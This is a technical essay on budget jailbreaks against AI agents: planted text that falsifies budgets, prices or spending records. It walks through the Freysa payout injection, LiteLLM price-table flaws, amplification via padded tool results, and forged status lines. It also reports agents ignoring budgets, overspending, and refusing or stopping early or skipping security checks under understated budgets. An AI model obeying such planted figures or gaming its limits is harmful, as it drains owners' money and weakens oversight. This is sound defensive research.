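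A false quote is easier to stop when payment is a separate step for an exact amount, because software can refuse a charge higher than the quote. Software cannot do this for services that bill by use, because nobody knows the amount until the work is finished.

### Mistaking what a call does

An agent that knows the right price for every operation can still apply the wrong price if it misunderstands what a call does. SatGate gives the example of an agent that believes it is making a simple text query when it is generating an image, starting a fine-tuning job (further training of a model) or calling an expensive outside service.

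The harness can usually avoid the mistake because it receives the tool call and can look up the tool's price by name, even if the model's beliefs about what the tool does are wrong. But the name doesn't always determine the cost. A database tool may read one row or ten million, depending on the query, and the cost of a tool that starts another agent can vary almost without limit.

In a well-known case, an AI agent called Freysa misread its own payment function while holding a cryptocurrency prize in a public contest in November 2024. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), Freysa's instructions were never to send the money, whatever anyone said, and players paid a fee for each message trying to persuade it. The fee began at $10 and rose by 0.78% with every message, and 70% of the fees went into the prize. The 195 players made 482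 attempts. One unsuccessful player posed as a security auditor, and another appealed to trust between humans and machines.

The Decoder reports that the winner, who used the name p0pular.eth, got around the rule against sending money by redefining "approveTransfer", the function that paid out the prize, as a function for handling incoming payments. The winning message also claimed administrator access and stopped the agent from giving security warnings. It then announced a $100 contribution. Freysa called the function to accept it and sent p0pular.eth its entire balance of 13.19 ETH, about $47,000.

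Under the stopping rule, the estimated cost of that call was minus $100, because the agent expected to receive money. A call with a negative estimated cost passes a budget check even when no money remains. An accurate record of spending would not have helped, because the first call the agent should have stopped at emptied the account.

Freysa had no spending limit in the usual sense, but its instruction never to pay out amounts to a budget of zero. On that reading, the attack was a budget jailbreak that worked through a false belief about cost. It is a single success after hundreds of failed attempts, against an agent from 2024. The winning message also combined the redefinition with a false claim of authority, so the outcome doesn't show whether the redefinition would have worked alone.

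The attempt was also cheap compared with the prize. The Block says the fee had a cap of $4,500, while The Decoder says fees eventually reached that amount. At the growth rate The Block gives, the 482nd message would have cost about $420, so fees probably never reached the cap.

### Price tables in the harness

Harnesses and gateways that keep budgets in money need a price table to convert token counts into dollars. They often use the same table to estimate costs and to record spending, so a wrong entry corrupts both. If the table lists a tenth of the true price, a $20 budget allows $200 of real use. If it lists zero, recorded spending doesn't rise and the budget never runs out. A hard cap that depends on the table fails in the same way.

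Such errors can arise from the way LiteLLM loads its price table. According to LiteLLM's *Auto Sync New Models (Day-0 Launches)*, every LiteLLM process downloads the table from the project's public code repository when it starts, unless the operator has turned this off. If the download fails, LiteLLM uses an older copy that came with the software.

On 27 January 2026, a contributor's change added a stray bracket to LiteLLM's table of model prices and made the file unreadable. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that installations starting up during the next 20 minutes or so switched to their own older copies of the table without logging a warning. Those copies lacked some newer models. LiteLLM looks up prices only after the model has responded, and a failed lookup never blocks a call, so calls to the missing models went through and were recorded as costing nothing.

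The project rated the incident as low severity, which is fair if the table is only for reporting. It also makes sense not to let a broken price list interrupt customers' work. But for a budget, zero is the worst substitute for an unknown price, because it makes the call look free.

A model's price can be missing even when nothing has gone wrong. LiteLLM's *Model missing after Reload Price Data* explains that new price entries often go first to a development branch and reach the downloadable file in batches, sometimes a day or more later. Until a new model's entry arrives, LiteLLM records $0 for every call to it, so its use may not count against a budget. An operator who reloads the price table during this time will still see a message that the reload succeeded.

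If an operator explicitly sets a model's price to zero, LiteLLM also skips the budget checks for users, teams, organisations and the gateway as a whole. This suits a free model that a company runs on its own machines, but anyone who could set a paid model's price to zero would disable both the budget checks and the counting of spending.

An attacker who wants to change a price has several possible routes:

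- The public table accepts changes from outside contributors, and the January error came from one. Since then LiteLLM has added an automatic check of the file and a warning when an installation falls back to its older copy. A check for valid formatting would catch a stray bracket but not a well-formed entry with the decimal point in the wrong place.
- An operator can make LiteLLM download the table from another web address or from private storage. Whoever controls the file at that location controls the prices.
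- The LiteLLM library also lets the calling program pass its own price per token along with a call, which is useful for custom models. If an agent writes the code that makes its calls, a false price that it has read somewhere could end up in that code and then in the accounts. The documentation shows this option for the library, which runs inside the caller's program, and doesn't establish that a shared gateway would accept prices from its users.

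According to OSV's security advisory *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026), any logged-in user of a LiteLLM gateway could change its configuration before version 1.83.0, because the software didn't check for administrator rights. The advisory doesn't mention prices, but operators can set custom prices in the configuration, so an attacker could probably have lowered them directly. The same flaw also let attackers run code on the server and take over privileged accounts, so a false price is a fairly minor concern by comparison.

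None of these LiteLLM cases is a known attack on a budget, but they show that an error in the table can go unnoticed because the model still answers and the token counts are still correct. A limit set in tokens would still work, since it doesn't depend on converting tokens into money. Operators can also check whether the table their gateway has loaded has the same identifier as the current public version, but this won't catch errors in the public version itself.

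### Correct prices and wrong totals

Even with the correct price per token, an agent can badly underestimate a run if it assumes that every call will use about as many tokens as the early ones. The cause is the resent history. If the first input has *P* tokens and each tool result adds *T* tokens, *N* calls process this many input tokens:

*NP* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 × *T*

This is the sum given earlier for an agent's growing bill, ignoring the text that the model adds. If the first input is 1,000 tokens and each tool result is 2,000 tokens, the second call sends 3,000 tokens, which an agent might reasonably take as the size of a typical call. The table compares the actual totals with the totals under that assumption.

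| Call | Input to this call | Actual total so far | Total at 3,000 per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| 5 | 9,000 | 25,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 19,000 | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 20 | 39,000 | 400,000 | 60,000 |

After twenty calls, the true total is 400,000 tokens, almost seven times the expected 60,000. The estimate still looks cautious at the second call, so an early check would not reveal the problem.

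Suppose the agent has a budget of 60,000 input tokens and plans to make 20 calls, expecting each to use 3,000. If its record is accurate, it sees after seven calls that it has used 49,000 tokens and has 11,000 left. It still expects the next call to use 3,000, so it goes ahead, but the call uses 15,000. The agent stops 4,000 tokens over budget with 12 calls left. If it instead keeps its own record by adding 3,000 for each call, it makes all 20 calls and believes it has used exactly its budget.

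The difference in money can be much smaller, because many providers charge less for repeated text. Of the 400,000 tokens, 39,000 are new and 361,000 are repeats. If repeats cost a tenth of the normal price, and storing them for reuse costs nothing extra, the bill is the same as for 75,100 tokens at full price. The estimate of 60,000 is then only a fifth too low. Over a longer run, repeats are still the largest cost. Bai and colleagues analysed the bills for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that rereading stored context cost the most in every phase of the work, even though those tokens had the lowest price.

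Tool results usually vary in size, and one large result early in a run can add more to the total cost than several later ones. Ouyang and colleagues give the general rule that text added to the context in one part of a run adds its full length to the input of every later call. If an agent reads a 10,000-token page during call 5 of a 30-call run and the page stays in the context, it adds 250,000 input tokens over the remaining 25 calls. A price list for the tool would show only the cost of fetching the page.

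An attacker can exploit this growth without stating any false price. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls a remote tool that the agent already uses. The tool returns plausible results padded with extra text, along with a reason to call it again. The paper tests six variants, which raise the cost by enlarging the history, prompting the model to write more, or prolonging the exchange. These are amplification attacks, because they raise the real cost of the work. They also give the agent a false belief about its costs if it projects the cost of the whole run from its first few calls.

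Across 243 runs with six families of models, including harmless runs for comparison, the largest session processed 14,293 times as many input tokens as its first call. That ratio overstates the financial damage, because sessions began with a trigger of only 2 to 10 tokens. In the worked example above, cutting the first input from 1,000 tokens to 10 would lower the total slightly, to 380,200 tokens, but raise the ratio from 400 to 38,020.

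The dollar figures are a better guide. Zhang and colleagues had prices for 69 attacks and nine harmless sessions. The median attack cost about $0.72. The most expensive attack cost $3.40, about 136 times as much as the most expensive harmless session ($0.025), although nine sessions are a small sample for comparison. These costs are calculated with all input, including repeated text, at the normal input price, so a provider that discounts repeated text could charge less.

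The researchers used actual discounts in a separate experiment on 12 tasks with two providers. They ran each task in three ways: keeping the full tool results in the context, deleting earlier results, and replacing earlier results with short summaries. Keeping the full results raised the average cost by 21% to 36%. Deleting them cost less, but on tasks that needed the earlier results, the agent succeeded only 2 times out of 12 with each provider, compared with 10 and 11 times when it had summaries. Zhang and colleagues also propose limits for the harness to apply before each new call.

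Longer runs processed much more input relative to their first input, as the formula predicts. With Llama-3.3-70B, all nine runs of the simplest attack ended within two turns, and the average session processed 22.6 times its first input. A variant that started with small results and enlarged them later averaged 385.7 times on the same model. Across models and attacks, the correlation between this ratio and the number of turns was 0.79. A forecast based on the first few calls would have missed most of the cost of the longer runs.

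## Whether budget figures change what agents do

A false balance or price makes an agent overspend only if the agent uses that figure to decide what to do next. An agent that never consults its budget can't be misled about it, but it also has nothing to make it stop spending. Experimental results are mixed on how common such agents are. Coding agents given a token budget have mostly ignored it. Agents that pay for each tool call have tended to spend more when the stated budget was larger and to make fewer calls when the stated price was higher.

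### Coding agents and token counters

The most direct negative result comes from Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*. Ramp had GPT-5.4 fix real software issues from SWE-bench Verified, using only a command line and a budget of 50,000 tokens per task. A live counter in the prompt showed the tokens used and remaining, with a warning that going over would end the run and fail the task. Ramp says the counter didn't meaningfully change success rates, average spending or the number of turns. No agent mentioned the budget in more than 14,000 messages from several model families, though that alone would prove little, since a model can act on a number without writing about it.

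Ramp then added a grade that fell as the agent used more tokens, and still saw no change. It also gave the agent a tool for requesting more budget, which the agent never used in over 5,000 turns. The agent had occasion to use it, because some runs reached the limit, and Ramp later assembled a set of 100 tasks from those runs.

The agents engaged with the budget only when Ramp forced them to choose between continuing and stopping at the limit. They approved more spending 97% of the time when continuing was the default, and 79% of the time when the prompt presented the two options neutrally. The change in wording thus lowered the approval rate by 18 percentage points, whereas the counter had no effect.

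Ramp sells spend-management software, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that spending control belongs outside the agent. Its post omits the number of forced choices and the average spending with and without the counter, so readers can't tell how large an effect the tests could have missed.

An academic experiment with fuller figures points the same way. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, separated the effect of a limit from the effect of telling the agent about it. Their main test used an open model, qwen3-coder-30B, on 136 short Python programs with a bug in each. The model submitted a complete corrected program on every turn and learned only how many hidden tests it had passed. The cap was 1,532 tokens, roughly enough for two attempts. Each condition had 544 runs:

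| Condition | Programs fixed | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No budget stated, no cap | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Cap enforced, nothing said | 53.5% | 630 |
| Cap enforced, neutral sentence added | 60.7% | 602 |
| Cap enforced and stated | 57.9% | 609 |

The neutral sentence is a placebo, about as long as the budget sentence, that says only that the task belongs to a batch of automated evaluations. Agents that read the budget sentence fixed 2.8 percentage points fewer programs than agents that read the placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.2 points fewer to 0.7 more. The two groups used almost the same number of tokens. A countdown on every turn did no better than a neutral line on every turn (58.0% against 58.7%). Three other wordings, including one that explained the consequences of going over budget, scored between 54.3% and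 58.7%.

The second row is the closest this experiment comes to a false budget. The prompt gave a total of 1,532 tokens, but the only real limit was a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000. The average run used six times the stated budget. That was 8% fewer tokens than a run with no budget sentence, but Nabi and colleagues had no uncapped placebo condition, so adding any sentence might have had the same effect. If a stated budget of 1,532 tokens doesn't restrain an agent, an attacker gains nothing by raising the figure to 15,320.

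The experiment covers a narrow case, though. The model was fairly small and compressed to run on ordinary processors, and the harness gave it few ways to economise. It could write a shorter program or withhold code for three replies, after which the harness ended the run. An agent that can choose between a cheap tool and an expensive one has more use for a budget figure.

### Agents that pay by the call

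In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that stated budgets had a large effect. They added invented prices to 765 tasks from StableToolBench, a test of multi-step tool use. Each task had a budget of 50 units and 20 available tools that cost 5 to 50 units per call. In one condition, the agent received no cost information. In another, its prompt gave the prices and its spending so far, but no software enforced the budget.

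| | GPT-4.1 mini, no cost information | GPT-4.1 mini, costs in prompt | GPT-5 nano, no cost information | GPT-5 nano, costs in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within budget | 34.5% | 67.2% | 24.7% | 87.6% |
| Average spending | 102.1 | 43.4 | 145.8 | 38.1 |
| Average price of the tools called | 28.2 | 24.2 | 27.8 | 20.1 |

Dividing average spending by average price suggests that GPT-4.1 mini cut its calls per task from about 3.6 to 1.8, and GPT-5 nano from about 5.2 to 1.9. The agents therefore saved mostly by making fewer calls and only partly by choosing cheaper tools. The experiment didn't test an irrelevant sentence as a placebo, but such a sentence seems very unlikely to cut spending by 57% and 74%. GPT-4.1 mini still went over budget in about a third of the runs where it saw accurate figures.

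These results show that agents respond to having cost information. They don't show how far spending follows the figure when somebody changes it. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *EcoAgent-Bench*, come closer to that because they kept the tasks fixed and varied the stated budget. In one of their tests, 72 questions had answers that a cheap search would turn up, and the agent could also pay 260 units for a deep-research tool it didn't need. Average spending rose with the budget for all three models:

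| Model | Budget of 90 | Budget of 240 | Budget of 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34 | 62 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet | 122 | 161 | 191 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 | 191 | 248 |

Wu, Gong and colleagues weren't studying attacks, and every budget in their test was genuine. But an agent that reads "480" in its prompt has no way of knowing whether its owner would agree. If the true budget had been 90 and someone had changed the prompt to 480, the last column would be the result of a budget jailbreak. The overspend factor would be 1.0 for GPT-5.4, 2.1 for Sonnet and 2.8 for Gemini. With the true figure it would have been 0.4, 1.4 and 1.3. (This assumes that the benchmark recorded overruns without cutting runs short, which seems likely because two of the models spent more than 90 on average.)

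A figure 5.3 times too high would have multiplied spending by between 1.6 and 2.6. On average, none of the models came close to spending 480 units, presumably because the questions were easy and there was little left to buy. Each question was run only once at each budget, so the ratios are only rough estimates, but all three models spent more with the larger budget.

Agents did not spend better when their budgets were larger. With a larger budget, Gemini went from using the deep-research tool on 1.4% of questions that did not need it to using it on 19.4%. On 115 questions that did need deep research, GPT-5.4 used the tool 0 times when the budget was too small to cover it, once when the budget was large enough and 3 times when it was larger still. GPT-5.4 usually stayed under budget because it answered or gave up early. An agent that behaves this way would spend little whatever budget figure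 an attacker supplied.

### Changing the price of a call

The closest experiment to a test of false prices is in *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models a web search tool and 500 questions about people, products and other entities drawn from real chat logs. For each question, the model decided whether to search. The prompt stated a total budget of $10,000 and a price per search, which the researchers varied from $0 to $10,000. At $20 the budget would cover a search for every question, at $50 it would cover 200 searches, and at $10,000 only one. The money was imaginary, so the stated price was unrelated to the real cost of a search, and nothing stopped the model from exceeding the budget.

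Most models searched less as the price went up, but they still went over budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed closest to budget, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Llama and Mistral models barely changed their behavior with the price, and Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-30B-IT often overspent even at prices above $50. The two models closest to budget may have overspent less partly because they search less in general. With no price in the prompt, they searched for 56% and 30% of the questions, while Gemma and Qwen3-30B-IT searched for more than 90%.

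A second version of the prompt gave the same budget, price and number of searches so far, but left out the number remaining. The models could have calculated it with one multiplication, one subtraction and one division, but every model failed to control its searching without it.

In the first version, raising the price also lowered the stated number of searches remaining, so the models may have been reacting mainly to that number. If so, an attacker who forges only the price would achieve less than one who forges the remaining count, unless the harness calculates the count from the forged price. Wu, Lee and colleagues didn't vary the price and the count separately, so we can't tell from their experiment which had more effect.

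Liu, Tian and colleagues also raised or lowered the prices of the most relevant tools by up to 50%. The success rate of agents guided only by a prompt shifted considerably. But the agents actually paid the new prices out of their budgets, so an agent could do worse simply because it could afford less.

### A status line that encourages spending

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, built a counter called the Budget Tracker to help agents make better use of their tool-call budgets. After every tool result, it adds a short block to the context with the number of calls used and remaining for each tool and an instruction to make the best use of the available resources. It also gives the agent advice at the start on how to behave when the budget is plentiful or nearly gone. They tested it on web research questions, with separate budgets for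 searching and for opening pages.

With 100 calls allowed for each tool, the tracker raised accuracy in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, by between 1.0 and 2.6 percentage points. Some of these gains are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The tracker was also compared with an agent that received no extra text, and in Nabi and colleagues' experiment, a placebo raised success by 7.2 points over no extra text. Their experiment used a different task and a much smaller model, but it shows that gains of this size needn't come from the budget figures.

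The paper also reports that the tracker cuts costs by 31.3%. This figure compares an agent with the tracker and a budget of 10 calls per tool to a plain agent with a budget of 100. On BrowseComp, a set of questions with hard-to-find answers, the two were about equally accurate, but the agent with the tracker cost 6.8 cents per question and the plain agent cost 9.9 cents. Some of the saving comes from the smaller budget, though. A plain agent with a budget of 10 cost only 5.2 cents, so at an equal budget the tracker raised the cost by 31%. It also raised accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8%, which may well justify the extra cost.

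The increase matters more to an attacker. Agents without the tracker often stopped with most of their budget unused because they believed they had found an answer or were stuck. With a budget of 100 searches, they made about 14. When the tracker showed how much budget was left, agents kept searching. A forged status line that overstates the remaining budget would probably have a similar effect, at least on questions where there is always another page to read.

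Liu, Wang and colleagues also tested a more direct nudge. Whenever the agent proposed an answer, the harness told the agent it still had tool budget and should search further before concluding. This improved the plain agent's accuracy up to a point, after which further spending didn't help. The message was true and came from the harness, but it was almost what an attacker would want to tell the agent. Because it combined a claim about the budget with an instruction to continue, the experiment doesn't show which of the two kept the agent working. The tracker's status block has the same problem.

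### Why the results differ

The two sets of experiments differ in several ways at once, so any explanation is partly a guess.

The unit of the budget may partly explain why results differ. The experiments by Ramp and by Nabi and colleagues counted tokens, while those that found clear effects counted calls or the price of calls. An agent choosing whether to search can apply "three searches left" directly to that choice. "38,569 tokens remaining" is harder to use because the number of tokens the next step will take is unknown, and models are bad at predicting their own token use. Nabi and colleagues raise this possibility and propose repeating their experiment with a limit on rounds instead of tokens.

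A budget figure may need to be already worked out, as well as in the same unit as the decision. In the web search experiment, the models had all the numbers they needed to calculate how many searches were left, but they still overspent badly when the prompt didn't state the result.

The task probably matters too. A research agent can nearly always stop early and give a worse answer, but a coding agent that stops before its fix works has failed. Ramp argues that, in its forced choice, refusing more budget would have been self-sabotage for an agent instructed to finish the task. Its agents also had only a command line, so they couldn't switch to a cheaper tool. These constraints don't fully explain the agents' behavior, because exceeding the budget would also have failed the task, and the agents did nothing to avoid that.

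Ramp's other suggestion is that models aren't trained to save tokens. *BAGEN*, by Lin and colleagues, is consistent with this. It found only a weak correlation, about 0.35, between a model's capability and how well it judged its budget, and training improved that judgement. Anthropic offers its task budgets on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and on the later Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but not on Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 or Haiku 4.5. The documentation doesn't give a reason, but the newer models may have been trained to use the countdown, since inserting a line of text would be just as easy with the older ones.

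The effect of wording is harder to assess. It made little difference in Nabi and colleagues' experiment, where the budget was background information, but it shifted Ramp's forced choices by 18 points. Ramp's agents had to answer a question about the budget, and the prompt's wording favoured one answer. An attacker might therefore achieve more by influencing how an agent sees the decision to continue than by changing a number the agent isn't using. Such an attack would override the stopping rule without needing a false figure.

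If training is a large part of the explanation, better budget awareness will make budget jailbreaks more effective. A model that reliably spends less when an accurate counter runs low should also spend more when a forged counter shows plenty left, unless its training also teaches it which counter to trust. Ramp's coding agents were hard to deceive about their budget only because they ignored it, which is not a desirable defence.

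### Making an agent believe it has less

An attacker can also understate the budget, so that the agent gives up or works less thoroughly. This is the reverse of a budget jailbreak, because the agent underspends. The attacker might want to sabotage a competitor's work or get something past an agent meant to check it. Suppose an agent reviews code changes with a budget of $20 and normally runs a full set of security tests that costs $5. If text in one of the files convinces it that only $1 remains, it may approve the change after a quick read.

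Anthropic warns developers that they can cause this problem by accident. If Claude's task budget is clearly too small, for example 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding, Claude may refuse the task, drastically reduce its scope or stop early with a partial result. Anthropic advises developers who see unexpected refusals to raise the budget before changing anything else. It also recommends measuring how many tokens similar tasks use without a budget and starting near the 99th percentile. Claude also thinks less as its budget runs down, so an understated budget could make its work less careful even when it appears to finish the job. Anthropic gives no figures for how often any of this happens.

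Agents can also be too cautious when their budget figures are accurate. In the tool-buying experiment, GPT-5 nano solved 48.5% of tasks when its prompt contained the costs. Liu, Tian and colleagues also built a planner that simulates the agent's next steps and blocks calls likely to lead to an overrun. The same model solved 76.0% of tasks with the planner, within the same budget. It exceeded its budget in 12.4% of runs without the planner, so overruns can explain less than half of the 27.5-point gap. The researchers attribute the rest largely to excessive caution. An attacker who understated the budget would presumably make such a model even more cautious.

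Nabi and colleagues' results suggest that budget jailbreaks would fail against some agents. When the prompt stated an unenforced budget far below what the agent could really spend, the agent fixed slightly more programs than when the prompt stated no budget. In another test, the enforced cap was 1,532 tokens, but the prompt stated about 1,020 to allow for the space the harness reserved for the model's reply. The agent fixed 58.7% of programs, compared with 57.9% when the prompt stated the full cap, though the 58.7% figure comes from only 138 runs.

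A hard cap doesn't protect against an understated budget, because it only sets a maximum. The problem is also easy to miss, since an agent that finishes a $20 job for $3 looks efficient and the provider's usage data will match the invoice. A monitor would have to compare the balance the agent believed it had with the real one, or notice that the agent had skipped a step. The simplest way to protect an important check is to have the harness run it, so that it happens even if the agent thinks it can't afford it.

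### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have deliberately given an agent a false budget or price and measured how much it overspent. Existing studies still provide partial evidence, because an agent responds to the figures it reads, whether or not they are true. *EcoAgent-Bench* shows roughly what happens when a prompt overstates the budget, and *To Call or Not to Call* does the same for a changed price. In both, however, the figures came from the developer's side and nothing contradicted them. An outside attacker usually has to put the false figure in a web page or tool result while the true one is still in the prompt.

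A direct test would combine three factors: a true or false budget, a true or false price, and a trusted or untrusted channel, which gives eight conditions. Suppose the true budget is $20 and each call really costs $0.20, so the agent can afford 100 calls. The false budget is $40 and the false price is $0.10. An agent that follows its stopping rule exactly would then have these overspend factors:

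| What the agent believes | If it adds up its spending at the stated price | If the harness reports actual spending |
|---|---|---|
| True budget, true price | 1 | 1 |
| Double budget, true price | 2 | 2 |
| True budget, half price | 2 | 1 |
| Double budget, half price | 4 | 2 |

The two errors multiply in the first column because the agent believes it can afford 400 calls, which cost $80. In the second column, the false price barely changes the total because the record is accurate.

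Comparing real agents' spending with this table would show how they used the figures. An agent that ignored budgets would spend about the same in all eight conditions, as Ramp's coding agents probably would. An agent that relied on its developer's prompt but not on its tools would match the table when the false figures came from the prompt and stay near 1 when they came from a tool result. An agent that treated all text alike might follow whichever figure it had read last.

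If a false budget appears in a tool result while the true one remains in the prompt, an agent might reject the false figure because it conflicts with the prompt, not because it came from a tool. A false budget that replaces the true one in the prompt creates no such conflict, so comparing the two conditions doesn't isolate the effect of the source. Extra runs in which the tool result is the agent's only source of budget information would separate these explanations. Runs with a neutral sentence in the same place as the false figure would show how much any added text changes spending.

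The task also has to offer at least $80 worth of useful work. A hard cap at the true budget would stop the agent before it could overspend, so the test needs a much higher safety limit that the agent doesn't know about. It also needs many runs, because token use varies so much between runs of the same task that a handful wouldn't reliably show whether spending had doubled.

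## Why a limit the agent keeps for itself fails

No experiment has measured a budget jailbreak directly, but the case against a self-tracked limit doesn't need one. It rests on three steps:

1. An agent that keeps its own limit stops when the text in its context indicates that the money has run out.
2. People other than the owner can add text to that context through web pages, tool results and stored memories.
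3. Anyone whose text the agent relies on can therefore move the point at which it stops, or remove it.

This argument shows that the limit depends on the model using the right text, not that the attack usually works. The model may rely on the true budget in its prompt rather than a false one elsewhere. But an owner who sets a limit of $20 presumably wants it to hold even when the model uses the wrong text.

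Most useful work requires the agent to read untrusted text, so keeping such text away from it is rarely a practical way to block the attack. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences against injection, and none combined strong protection, good task performance and low delay. Some defences that check an agent's actions raised its running costs to as much as three times the normal level, at which a $20 budget pays for less than $7 of work.

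An agent can keep itself within a budget only if it adjusts its spending to the budget figure it reads, so a false figure can mislead it. In experiments, Ramp's coding agents ignored the figure, so it did not limit their spending.

To escape the dilemma by acting on true figures and rejecting false ones, an agent would have to correctly identify the source of every figure it reads, over runs of hundreds of calls.

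### How far an obedient agent overspends

An agent that always stays within its budget by its own count can still overspend by a large factor. Let *B* be the true budget and *B′* the budget the agent believes it has. Let *c* be the true cost of a call and *c′* the cost the agent believes. Let *f* be the share of calls that appear in the agent's record, so that *f* = 0.8 means one call in five is missing from it.

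After *N* calls, the agent's record shows spending of *N* × *f* × *c′*. The agent stops when this reaches *B′*, which happens after *B′*/(*f* × *c′*) calls. Each of those calls really cost *c*. Multiplying by *c* and dividing by the true budget gives:

overspend factor = (*B′*/*B*) × (*c*/*c′*) × (1/*f*)

Suppose the true budget is $20 and each call costs $0.50. The agent believes it has $40 and that each call costs $0.10, and its record omits a fifth of its calls. The table adds these errors one at a time.

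| Errors so far | Calls made | Money spent | Overspend factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | $20 | 1 |
| Budget believed to be $40 | 80 | $40 | 2 |
| Price also believed to be $0.10 | 400 | $200 | 10 |
| A fifth of calls also missing from the record | 500 | $250 | 12.5 |

The agent made 500 calls, recorded 400 of them at $0.10 each, and stopped when it believed it had spent exactly $40. A gate that charged the true price against the true budget would have refused the 41st call, after the agent had spent $20.

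These errors multiply, so several small ones can cause more overspending than an owner might expect. Suppose an agent believes its budget is 25% higher than it is, believes prices are 20% lower than they are, and fails to record a fifth of its calls. Each error alone would make it spend 1.25 times its real budget. Together they make it spend 1.95 times that budget, or about $39 on a $20 budget. Some of these errors may exist before any attacker arrives. If an agent's record already misses a fifth of its calls, an attacker who doubles its budget figure raises its spending from 1.25 to 2.5 times the real budget.

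The three terms also differ in how much an attacker can inflate them. To get a factor of 100 from the budget alone, an attacker has to convince the agent that a $20 job has a $2,000 budget, which looks odd. The other two terms grow without limit as the believed price or the recorded share approaches zero, and an agent that believes the price is $0.00 can work for a long time without seeing a suspicious number.

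The formula assumes that the price per call is constant and that the agent records each call at the price it believes. If the agent records actual charges instead, the price term drops out, although the last call may still cause an overrun. The agent in the example would then stop after 100 calls, having spent $50. The formula gives a maximum because the agent may run out of work first. A single forged entry doesn't change *f*. Deleting $10 of recorded spending once, for example, has the same effect as adding $10 to *B′*.

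### The same mistake in older software

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. A malicious user could be authorised to use the machine and run his own programs, so keeping outsiders off wasn't enough to protect it. A hijacked agent is in much the same position, because it holds valid credentials and its owner has authorised it to spend.

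The proposed solution was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, check every attempt, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

A self-tracked limit meets none of them. The checking mechanism is the model plus its context, and outsiders can write to the context. Nothing forces the model to compare its spending with its budget before a call, and the coding agents that never mentioned their budgets may never have done so. Nobody can test a large language model on every context it might meet, so a thousand runs in which it stopped on time don't guarantee that it will stop on the next one. Ordinary code can make the comparison in a few lines, which people can check. Unlike a list of permissions, a spending limit also needs a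 running total, which the mechanism has to protect too.

*CWE-602*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), describes a server that relies on its client to carry out a check meant to protect the server. For a budget, the client is the agent and the server is whatever gives it access to the owner's money. The entry recommends repeating on the server every security check that the client makes.

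MITRE's *CWE-807* describes a protection mechanism that depends on an input an untrusted party can change. In one of its examples, a medical-records program skips the password check for any visitor whose browser holds a cookie marked "authenticated", which visitors can set themselves. A sentence in a web page stating that an agent's limit no longer applies would be the same kind of input.

A budget gate outside the agent can still fail if it relies on the agent to report what each call cost, because the agent may be wrong. If each call costs $0.50 but the agent reports $0.10, a gate with a $20 budget would let through 200 calls, which would cost $100 in total.

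Online shops made the same mistake with prices. ISS X-Force's *Form Tampering Vulnerabilities in Several Web-Based Shopping Cart Applications* (2000) names eleven programs that put an item's price in a hidden field of the order form and accepted whatever price came back, so a customer could change it before ordering. Several tried to check which page the order had come from, but the browser supplies that information too, and orders went through when it was missing. MITRE's *CWE-472* lists hidden fields among the values that developers wrongly assume nobody can change. Developers make the same assumption when they rely on a remaining balance kept in an agent's context.

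ISS X-Force recommended that shops stop relying on the browser to set the price. Shops that couldn't replace their software could check each completed order by hand, though this might come too late if the site charged cards immediately. Checking an agent's spending against the monthly invoice can also come too late.

A shop could also attach a checksum made with a secret key to detect an altered form. This works only if the checksum covers the value the shop later uses. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-3530* (2025) describes a WordPress shopping cart that calculated its checksum from one field and took the displayed product from another, which let a buyer pay for a cheaper product than the one he ordered.

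The analogy overstates the attacker's power, because a shopper controls his whole browser, whereas someone attacking an agent usually controls only a page or tool that the agent reads. But an attacker can still succeed by persuading the agent. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes a trial of GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trains to find injection attacks, against an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut the price of a stocked item to $0.50, list an expensive new item at the same price and cancel another customer's order. The article calls $0.50 "the floor". If ordinary software enforced that minimum, it was the one part of the pricing the attacker couldn't change.

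### Models are becoming harder to inject

One reply is that better models will stop falling for planted text, and the trend does support this. The security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark of 1,130 indirect attacks in 28 scenarios that involve coding, tools and graphical interfaces. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives these chances that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

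| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

The rate for Opus 5 was 0.2% on a single attempt. If that rate applied to the attack above, which costs the owner $230 more than the budget, the expected loss would be $0.46 per attempt. Many owners could accept that. For small budgets, a resistant model may remove most of the attacker's incentive.

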